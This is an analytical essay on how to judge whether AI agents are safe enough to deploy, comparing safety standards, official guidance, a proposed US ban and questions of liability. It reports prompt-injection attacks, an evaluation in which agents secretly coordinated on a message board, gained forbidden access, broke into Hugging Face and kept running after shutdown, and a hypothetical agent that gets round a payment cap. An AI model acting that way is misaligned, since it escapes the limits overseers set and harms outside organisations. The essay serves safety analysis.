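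Abandonment also requires others to do the same. Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that models with similar abilities will spread whatever one company does. In August 2026 Schneier estimated that US companies were only a few months ahead, and pointed to Kimi K3, a free and open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Schneier concludes that restricting access to models, mandating kill switches and pausing research are all "futile" without an international agreement, and that defenders therefore need the best models available.

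"Futile" is too strong, because even a few months' delay gives defenders time to repair software. Schneier's argument is also about who can use a capable model, not what a particular agent can reach. The shop can keep its agent away from the main account whatever Moonshot releases. But as capable models spread, better attackers will target the shop's gate even if the shop never upgrades its own agent. A company that refuses to use agents will face them too.

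### Counting incidents

Rates of harm per unit of activity, such as harmful events per million tool calls, could help to separate these views. Safety researchers similarly count car deaths per 100 million miles, because the total depends on how much people drive. Perrow used a similar measure for nuclear plants, reactor-years of operation. The industry had 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, but fewer than 35 came from plants that large, which was too few to establish that they were safe.

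| Claim | What the figures would show if it were true |
|---|---|
| Wider access cancels the gain | Harm per call falls after a new safeguard, but total harm returns to its old level |
| Better agents defeat fixed barriers | Newer models escape the same unchanged sandbox more often |
| Companies learn from failures | Known kinds of failure become rare after someone publishes them |
| Some accidents are unavoidable | Known failures stop, but new combinations keep appearing |

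Testers could check the claim about fixed barriers now by running each new model in last year's sandbox. Testing the other predictions requires records from ordinary use, and no developer appears to publish an incident rate for that. Anthropic's figures on serious harm cover only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. OpenAI has published how often a model probed beyond its permitted limits over one training run, and the rate rose. That is the right kind of measurement, but it covers a single model in training.

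Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that the public has no way of knowing whether such incidents have happened 100 times this year. According to the newsletter Interconnects, there have probably been others that companies did not find or report. Better monitoring would also raise the recorded rate even if agents behaved as before, so a company would have to publish how it looked for incidents as well as how many it found.

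Serious incidents may also be too rare to count reliably. If one call in 10 million caused serious harm, a sample the size of Anthropic's 998,481 tool calls would contain no such call about 90% of the time. Researchers would need to observe about 30 million calls without an incident to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10 million.

Near-misses accumulate faster than accidents. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* points out that aviation safety programmes record them even when nobody gets hurt. The shop's gate can already produce similar data by logging every refund call it refuses. Some of those calls will be honest requests that break a rule, so an employee would have to check a sample before the shop could treat a rise in refusals as a rise in attacks.

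## What counts as safe enough

If the shop counted every incident, it would know how much its refund agent loses to fraud, but not how much loss it should accept. People who agree on the figures can still disagree about that. Critics and defenders of agents also accuse each other of changing the standard whenever the evidence turns against them.

### Changing the test after the result

Moving the goalposts means changing the test for success after seeing the result, without a new reason. Revising a test because the facts have changed is different, though it can look similar. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sensibly says that inspectors should press for stronger controls if sound evidence shows a hazard is significantly more dangerous than people thought, and accept weaker ones if it is significantly less dangerous.

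Suppose a critic says that no agent should run without a sandbox. When the developer builds one, the critic asks for a sandbox that nobody could ever escape. When the developer moves the agent to a computer with no network connection, the critic calls the agent useless. The developer, meanwhile, first promises that the agent will be secure. After a break-in, the developer claims only that it is less risky than before, and after a second break-in, only that the benefit is worth the risk. Each statement might be reasonable alone, but both sides are wrong to change their test only because they disliked the result of the old one.

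Schneier wrote in August 2025 that no agentic system was secure against prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, still calls prevention "impossible in the general case" but adds that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The claim of general impossibility is stronger than the known proofs support, but Schneier did not raise the standard for security when the results improved.

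Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year, and admitted to predicting a headline-grabbing attack every six months without one happening. In early August Willison described how agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute had attacked real people and organisations, but three days later still treated the forecast as open. That is defensible, because the forecast was about the agents programmers use, and its worst case was a prompt injection that spreads from one computer to the next. But the forecast had a deadline and no exact test, so a less careful forecaster could have claimed the incident as a success.

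Anthropic's statements are harder to reconcile. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the company's 1% attack success rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". Cherny later called the problem "largely solved" in practice. The tests were different and the models had improved, so this may be an honest revision, but it is hard to tell without knowing what rate would have counted as solved. Cat Wu, also of Anthropic, told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". These are different standards, and the evidence Anthropic published in August supports only the second. In a trial with the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode's classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

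Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode and put its success rate at 80%. Claude Code unpacked a downloaded archive and ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. Willison accepted a reader's point that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a stranger's instruction. A developer could therefore leave the attack out of its prompt injection figures, even though the malicious program had run on the user's computer. It is safer to define a successful attack by the harm it does than by its type.

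### No serious harm, or no more than a person would do

The strictest standard is that an agent must have no possible way to cause serious harm. It resembles the security engineer's rule that a fix for a known vulnerability must work every time, but extends it from a single fix to everything an agent might do. Alderson accepts the rule for fixes, but also says that "nobody sane claims any system is 100% secure".

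One standard requires the developer to show that no path to serious harm exists. In practice, an agent can pass only if nothing it can reach or influence matters much. The best objection is in HSE's guide, which states that nobody can entirely eliminate the risk of an activity without stopping it. If a shop stops using its agent to issue refunds, employees will issue them instead, and they can empty the account just as the agent can. Both arrangements fail the standard, so it cannot help the shop choose between them.

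A second standard is that an agent must be no worse than a human doing the same job. People often apply it to self-driving cars, though it too has no clear founding text. Anthropic used it for auto mode, testing whether the product was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". To apply this standard, a developer has to choose which person to compare the agent with and measure both on the same task. The average user was a low bar, since the testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the dangerous commands. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

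The main problem is that people are not a safe baseline for every job. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither accident required stealth, only access to a system where one accepted change could do enormous damage. An agent with that access could be at least as safe as the people it replaced and still be too dangerous.

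### As low as reasonably practicable

A third standard comes from a British case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether securing the roadway had been reasonably practicable. It held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. British regulators call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

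The burden is on whoever creates the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. There is no formula for cases between these extremes. HSE explains in more detailed guidance that a greater risk justifies a greater imbalance between cost and benefit. A company cannot use its inability to pay as an excuse, and a practice may be inadequate even if the whole industry follows it. By that reasoning, a developer could not defend running an agent without a sandbox on the grounds that everyone else does the same.

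HSE applies the test to people's health and safety, but the shop's figures can illustrate it. Noticing fraud after two days instead of 32 would save the shop roughly $740 a year in expected losses. Under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the shop would buy faster monitoring only if it cost less than that. If a cost counted as grossly disproportionate once it exceeded three times the benefit (an invented figure), the shop would have to buy the monitoring at any price up to about $2,200.

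Critics of agents can reasonably object that ALARP can take the activity itself for granted. HSE says that if the essence of a business depends on a certain design, the regulator cannot stop the business from operating by rejecting that design, and can only ask how to reduce the risk. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a company that defines its business as "refunds by AI agent" would be claiming to be one. If the company's business is selling lamps, the agent is one of several ways to handle refunds, and the company should choose the way with the least remaining risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

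### Weighing benefits and writing a case

A more permissive standard requires the benefits to exceed the expected harm. It comes from cost-benefit analysis, which entered US law in 1936, when Congress required that the benefits of federal flood-control projects exceed their costs, whoever received the benefits. Anthropic reasons similarly when it writes that the growing disadvantage of not deploying agents tips the calculation "heavily toward adoption, as long as products can be made safe". That condition leaves open what counts as safe.

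The developer has to estimate both the benefits and the harm. But a critic who recommends refusal has to do some of this estimating too, since refusal also has drawbacks. The most serious objection to adding up benefits and harm is that it can be unfair, because the total can be positive even when the developer gets the benefits and strangers suffer the harm. HSE also notes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, a difference that doesn't show up in a total.

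The last of the five standards is a written safety case for one stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. The developer has to prove the case. Safety cases developed in response to disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

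Hawkins gives the example of a safety case for an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the case specifies which pump it covers and what counts as routine use. It defines "adequately safe" to mean that the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection are each as low as reasonably practicable, and it deals with each risk separately. A safety case thus needs to take its threshold from some other standard, but it adds a written argument that other people can challenge.

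The strongest objection to safety cases is that writing one can take the place of making the system safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Haddon-Cave's official report found that the aircraft's safety case missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The report called this a "culture of paper safety" (quoted in MIT Energy Initiative, *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*). But according to Hawkins, it also concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft.

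Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias because the people who write them start by presuming that the system is safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this objection credible, but they reject the criticism that developers only ever produce safety cases after finishing the system. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes Leveson as writing that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. That comparison is weak unless it accounts for the inherent danger of offshore drilling.

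*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a formal verification certificate can make people expect general safety, when it proves only that an agent meets a specification that may leave out important dangers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is more careful. Its worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp argues only that someone could make the case for deployment once RobotCorp has added the specified controls and produced the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. A safety case is more believable if it can conclude that a system is not yet ready to deploy. The paper also lists "defeaters", facts that would undo a claim.

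### Three agents under five standards

Three hypothetical agents show how much the choice of standard matters. The first searches public web pages and writes notes on competitors' prices for a market analyst. It has no private data and cannot change anything. The second is the shop's refund agent, with its gate and daily cap. It pays from an account that holds $1,000,000. The third can open and close switches on a national power grid without an engineer's approval.

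| Standard | Research agent | Refund agent | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible serious harm | Passes | Fails, since the gate might fail | Fails |
| No worse than a human | Probably passes | Unknown until the shop tests both | Not shown |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Passes | Fails until the shop adds cheap precautions | Fails |
| Benefits exceed expected harm | Passes | Passes | Nobody can tell |
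| Written safety case | Passes with a short one | Could pass for small refunds | No convincing case yet |

The research agent passes because of its stated use. If a doctor used it to look up drug doses, a misleading answer could kill someone, and the agent would fail the first standard even though its tools were the same.

Suppose the refund agent saves 15 hours of staff time a week at $20 an hour, or $15,600 a year. That is far more than the expected loss of $1,292, so the agent passes the cost-benefit test. It fails the ALARP test because the shop has neglected obvious precautions, such as checking refunds daily and keeping only $2,000 in the account the agent can reach. With those precautions it would probably pass, and if it also had no way to reach the rest of the money, it would meet the strictest standard too. To compare the agent with its staff, the shop could give both the same few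 hundred claims, some of them known to be false, and count how many false claims each approves and how many valid ones each refuses.

The grid agent fails the ALARP test because engineers already run grids with conventional control software, and using a language model only to advise them would avoid much of the added risk. Whether its benefits outweigh its risks is harder to judge. Suppose it saves $20 million a year but might cause a $10 billion blackout. If the chance of that blackout is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $10 million a year, so the savings outweigh it. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 million a year, which exceeds the savings. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance was below 1 in 1,000 a year, the agent's operators would need about 3,000 years without such a blackout. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture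 Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for safety-critical uses, because nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance.

The research agent fails none of the standards, and the grid agent does not clearly meet any of them. The choice of standard matters most for agents like the shop's, which can do real but limited damage.

### Comparing agents with an ideal

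Defenders often complain that critics compare agents with perfection. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, made a similar complaint about economists. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), people who take the "nirvana approach" look for differences between an existing arrangement and an ideal one, and if they find any, conclude that the existing one is inefficient. Demsetz thought the relevant choice was "between alternative real institutional arrangements". The ideal could still serve as a yardstick if people measured every real option against it.

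The charge of demanding perfection is fair against anyone who rejects a refund agent because it sometimes pays false claims, without asking how often employees pay them. It is less fair against the AI Now Institute, which recommends not using an agent. That is a real alternative, since most organisations did without agents until recently, but it still has to be compared with a contained agent doing the same job. disesdi's position is more open to the charge, because if any agent safe enough to use is only an automated workflow, no real agent could ever be safe enough.

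Demsetz also named three fallacies common in the nirvana approach: that the grass is greener elsewhere, that lunch can be free, and that people could be different. Developers can commit them too. A company that relies on approval prompts commits the third, because it assumes that its users will read them. A company that compares its current staff with next year's agent, including safeguards that nobody has built yet, is also comparing something real with an ideal.

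A comparison of the shop's options should include the cost of refusing the agent. With its gate, the agent saves $15,600 a year in staff time and has an expected loss of $1,292, so refusing it would cost the shop about $14,300 a year. Without a gate, the expected loss is $50,000, so refusing it would save about $34,400. The case for refusal therefore depends heavily on containment, and a critic cannot settle it by describing an agent that has none.

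There is good evidence that agents now do substantial work, at least in programming. Willison reported in January writing less than 10% of code by hand since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out in late 2025, and said many other expert programmers had seen the same change. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe that uses agents to build and check its pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in over 30 languages, and engineers review the finished changes. At Nuro, agents run research experiments overnight and people review the results in the morning.

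It is harder to estimate how much of this value would be lost if models weren't allowed to execute tool calls. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25% more sets of code changes. But users may have chosen auto mode because they were already productive, and the number of changes is a poor measure of their value. The figure also compares two ways of using an agent, so it can't show what would be lost without one. For work such as Adobe's, where people can check the result before it takes effect, the benefits probably justify the risk. They don't justify also giving the agent a payment account, since most of the value doesn't depend on it.

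### Warning signs that become normal

Critics argue that developers get used to danger. They call this the normalization of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined while studying the loss of Challenger. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, Rehberger applies the idea to companies that let a model's output trigger consequential actions and then drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Willison (2025) recommended the essay and later admitted to the same habit. Willison runs coding agents with almost unlimited access and thinks "oh, it's fine" each time the computer is unharmed.

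Users' settings are what one would expect if people were relaxing their rules merely because nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. And 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Some of these people may have put the agent in a sandbox first, in which case the change was sensible.

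Developers have missed warnings too. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Alderson, that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. As a result, the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI also let its evaluation continue after staff found the agents' message board.

These cases show that people missed real warnings, but not necessarily that they had come to accept danger. If nine alarms in ten are false, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right 90% of the time, and stopping work for each one would cause a lot of needless delay. Alderson makes a similar point about how false alarms reduce trust in a monitoring system. The mistake is to stop checking whether the dismissed alarms were really false. A company could have a second person investigate a random sample of them to find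 out whether its reviewers were judging alarms accurately or dismissing them out of habit.

The charge can also become impossible to answer if critics treat every relaxed rule as deviance. HSE permits weaker controls when evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought. That evidence should come from a test the system could have failed. In June, Willison described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to get secrets out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and all 6,000 attempts failed. That is better evidence than 6,000 ordinary emails without an incident, because the senders were trying to cause one. Willison took it as a sign that training was working, but still advised against any live system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. A better attacker might succeed, and the challenge did nothing to reduce the damage a successful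 attack could do.

### Fixing the standard in advance

The best protection against both charges is to write down the standard before seeing the results. The standard needs to specify the harm, its limit, the test, and the result that would require withdrawing the agent. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* takes this approach to isolation, calling a sandbox "a falsifiable claim" and listing seven properties that anyone can check.

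DeepMind's safety case lacked some of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the case never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted DeepMind to explain what behaviour would invalidate the case, because the company was working to improve some of the abilities the case assumed the model lacked. DeepMind did choose to publish its safety case, which is more than most developers have offered.

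The shop's standard could fit on one page:

| Item | What the shop writes down |
|---|---|
| Harm | Refunds that an attacker obtains by controlling the agent |
| Limit | $1,000 for any one attack |
| Test | Every three months, and before any change of model or tools, a tester sends false refund calls straight to the gate without warning the staff |
| Withdrawal | The gate allows a call that breaks its rules, or the total passes $1,000 before anyone notices |

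The limit follows from the $500 daily cap and the aim of noticing fraud within two days. The test assumes that the attacker already controls the model, so better scores from a new model don't make up for a gate that fails. If the shop wants to raise the cap to $2,000 a day, it has to write a new limit first and explain what has changed. It should set a separate limit on turning away honest customers, because otherwise it could meet the standard by refusing everyone.

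Critics can commit themselves in the same way. Alderson would call prompt injection largely solved if there were a clear path to a 0% success rate, or a 0% rate "in, certain, predictable circumstances". That is more than most critics have offered, but it needs a test. Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios for Anthropic, and no attack succeeded. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, about 4% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Alderson could say how many scenarios, and what kind of attacker, would be enough.

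The grid agent's operators can name the harm and perhaps a limit, but they have no test that covers rare failures, and the result that would make them withdraw the agent might be a blackout. If no acceptable test could reveal the danger before a disaster, that is a good reason to refuse the agent, even for someone who thinks its expected benefits are large.

A withdrawal rule also needs someone who will apply it. Alderson points out that OpenAI's responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing, "and then the run carried on". The shop should name the employee who switches off the refund tool when a test fails, and let that person do it without asking for approval.

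## Where law, official guidance and company rules draw the line

The shop can choose its own standard and appoint someone to enforce it, but outsiders also influence what its agent may do. A government can ban a use of agents, attach conditions to it, or let companies decide and hold them liable for any harm. Security agencies in five countries have recommended conditions. A bill in the US Congress would impose a ban, and US investigators are examining whether companies have broken existing laws.

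### Advice from security agencies

The test David C proposed for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is whether a system can tolerate the remaining risk. It has no fixed threshold, so each organisation decides for itself, and a bank and a lamp shop could reach different answers about the same agent.

David C also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. A company that believes such a claim may stop accounting for the risk. Another recommendation is to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and a run of refused refund calls may be the first sign of one.

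The blog post, whose advice is not binding, compares the present with the early years of SQL injection. Researchers first described that attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind many websites without protecting them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most software in the same way.

CISA (2026) announced on 1 May that the centre and five other agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand, had issued stricter advice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad or unrestricted access.

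Read literally, this would rule out much of what people now do with agents. It would exclude most programming agents, because a company's source code is usually sensitive. It would probably also exclude the shop's refund agent, even with its gate, because that agent handles customers' orders and pays out money.

But the agencies don't keep to that reading. In their introduction they recommend only low-risk tasks, while in their conclusion they recommend "beginning with" such tasks and deploying agents incrementally. They also give detailed rules for approving high-stakes actions, which would have little purpose if agents never took such actions. The advice makes most sense as a default that an organisation may depart from as it gathers evidence that its controls work.

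The main condition is that a person must approve a high-impact action before the agent takes it. Designers or operators have to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself. The agencies' examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. System resets are rare enough for someone to consider each one, but many agents send data out of the network all day. An organisation would do better to use a policy gate to restrict where those agents can send data, and ask a person only about exceptions.

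The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Yang found that language models often miss the same dangerous actions, so several agents probably add less protection than their number suggests.

One of the agencies' hypothetical cases shows why they emphasise permissions so heavily. An organisation gives an agent write access across the file system to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every device and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions let it delete the logs even when the person asking is outside the privileged IT group. A rule tying the agent's permissions to those of the person asking would have stopped the deletion. Training the model to ignore planted text would not have helped, because the insider was a user.

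The agencies also tell organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping the work. Organisations would then be comparing real options, as Demsetz wanted, and could decide against agents without claiming that agents are inherently unacceptable. Until standards mature, the agencies would put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. That resembles the British ALARP test, but the agencies don't say how much extra weight safety should get.

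This guidance is not binding either, and it ends with a disclaimer that it is general material, not legal advice. It could still matter in a dispute, because a company that ignored a public warning from six agencies would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The December 2025 guidance on industrial systems draws a firmer line but is also voluntary.

### Microsoft's rules for its own models

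A company can also write rules for the model rather than for the people who deploy it. Microsoft AI opened a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code covers Microsoft's in-house models and bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the 37-page document to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

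The most important provision for tool calls requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Suppose the shop's agent has reached its $500 daily cap and the shop still owes an honest customer $60. An overeager agent might look for another way to pay, perhaps by issuing a gift card that the cap doesn't cover. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent should tell the customer that it cannot pay today. The customer has to wait, but the agent stays within the shop's limit.

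Singh writes that developers train agents to persist through difficult tasks, and that the agents in OpenAI's evaluation used their freedom to expand their access beyond what the company had authorized. The rule addresses this weakness because a model that accepts failure as a legitimate result has less reason to exceed its authorized access.

A model would learn the code's rule through training and might still break it, so the code is not containment. Microsoft would also have to reward its models for giving up at the right moment without teaching them to give up too early. The rule would be most useful alongside a gate that blocks the forbidden action if a model attempts it. The rule would bind only Microsoft, and only if the company adopts it.

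### A ban based on what a system can do

ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were introducing a much stricter measure. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

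The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would ban more than superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six "precursor" traits, characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

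Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading developers' current models. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who say in their press release that current models can do both of these things. Reason also cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. People could argue about whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but a model that automates research has the trait regardless of how much it speeds research up.

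The sponsors' summary gives some support to a narrower reading. The new agency would oversee the destruction of superintelligence, but only the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Developers could presumably keep some systems in use after removing such a capability. This would not help a company whose model had the capability on the day the law took effect, because the ban covers possession. The sponsors may accept that result, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. If they do, Reason's objection is an argument against the policy rather than evidence of a drafting mistake.

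The bill tests what a system can do, while containment limits what it can reach. The shop's refund agent may run on a model that can automate AI research, even though the shop gives it only a refund tool. If the "system" is the model, the shop may be deploying something illegal, however good its gate is. If the system includes the harness and its limits, the refund agent displays no forbidden trait, but a developer could then make a dangerous model legal by putting it in a sandbox. The sponsors would have good reason to resist that, because OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them.

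The definition of superintelligence raises a similar difficulty, because the summary leaves open which people a system has to match. Current models outperform most people at many written tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that they already qualify. A defendant could reply that the models should be compared with experts.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who suspected that a model had a forbidden trait and chose not to test for it might therefore face those penalties.

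In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said such a bill might attract Republican support. The term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the September bill, without a definition. A ban limited to self-improvement would probably not cover the refund agent or most other agents that businesses use.

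### Who answers when containment fails

Suppose an attacker gets $5,000 out of the shop in one day, despite the $500 cap. The company that trained the model, the vendor that sold the harness, the shop, and the employee who approved some of the refunds could all blame one another.

The six agencies tell organisations to settle this in advance by defining legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. They also give different recommendations to agent developers, vendors and operators. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company's Responsible AI Standard now also has separate chapters on the responsibilities of developers and deployers. These documents clarify people's duties, but they don't determine who compensates a victim.

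It is sensible to hold responsible whoever controlled the limit that failed. The vendor should answer for the loss if it promised a working cap and its code let the refunds through, but the shop should if it had switched the cap off. The model's developer deserves less blame for an ordinary prompt injection, since security agencies have warned everyone to expect it, but more if it told customers that the problem was solved. The employee who clicked "approve" is the easiest person to blame but may have had the least control, which is why Passi and Singh object to making users responsible for systems they cannot realistically supervise.

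It may be difficult to find out which limit failed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents approve payments together, each making only part of the decision. When a payment goes wrong, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. In another case, an attacker uses a purchasing agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted identity. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and no write access to the logs.

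Responsibility for the Hugging Face incident is easier to trace because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the tests. Singh argues that builders and deployers remain responsible for an agent's limits even when they did not anticipate exactly what it would do. That seems right, since limits are most valuable against actions nobody anticipated.

### The objection to calling agents "rogue"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words such as "rogue" and "autonomous" draw attention away from the people who set an agent's goals and limits. They warn that starting an investigation with the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

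They support this with a timeline, drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, that covers 64 days from the first warning signs:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access.
- On 5 July, an alert revealed that agents had administrator-level control of a shared software service.
- On 7 July, after partial repairs, OpenAI resumed the tests.
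- From 10 to 13 July, 700 of the agents took part in the break-in.
- On 23 July, three days after confirming that its models were involved, OpenAI shut down the research models.
- On 29 July, it found one last model checkpoint still running.

The decision to resume on 7 July is the best evidence for their argument, because no property of the model explains it. Singh proposes requiring a safety team to approve any restart and the company to record its evidence and reasons. The record would show whether staff had judged the whole evaluation safe or had only repaired the service.

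Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI decided that the agents should break into Hugging Face, and to prevent a repeat, engineers need to understand why the models tried. A company can be responsible for harm it didn't intend, so investigators can study the model's behaviour without excusing the company.

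They also cite OpenAI's firing of three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, but this is weaker evidence because the reasons are disputed. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its policies on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety. The researchers reject that account.

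If nobody can constrain an agent, as some critics say, a company could claim that it did everything possible and the agent escaped anyway. This is awkward for the critics, whose best reply is that a company which knows it cannot control an agent is responsible for choosing to run it. Defenders of containment have fewer excuses, because anyone who promises that a limit will hold whatever the model does has accepted responsibility for that limit.

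### US investigations and the burden of proof

By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a coalition of state attorneys general were investigating the incident, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had also opened their own investigations.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer-protection law. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) says the agency is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. An inquiry does not establish that either company broke the law.

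A rule against deception covers what a company claims about its agent, not the agent itself. A vendor may break the rule by selling a good sandbox as unbreakable, but may comply while selling a weak one if it describes the weaknesses accurately. A company can therefore be punished for pretending that containment has removed a risk, but it can also comply by promising less instead of making its agent safer.

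| Rule | What it forbids | What it requires | Who must prove what | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C's advice | Nothing, but it discourages uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk | Safeguards in ordinary code, and good logs | Each organisation judges its own system | No |
| The six agencies' guidance | Nothing, but it discourages broad access and sensitive tasks | A person's approval before high-impact actions | Each organisation assesses its own risks | No |
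| Microsoft's draft code | Resisting shutdown, hiding reasoning and working around rules | Failing the task instead | Nobody yet | Not until Microsoft adopts it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and any system with a precursor trait | A pause until a new agency has rules | Prosecutors would have to prove a violation | No, it is a bill |
| US consumer-protection law | Unfair or deceptive practices | Truthful claims about safeguards | The FTC has to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive | Yes |

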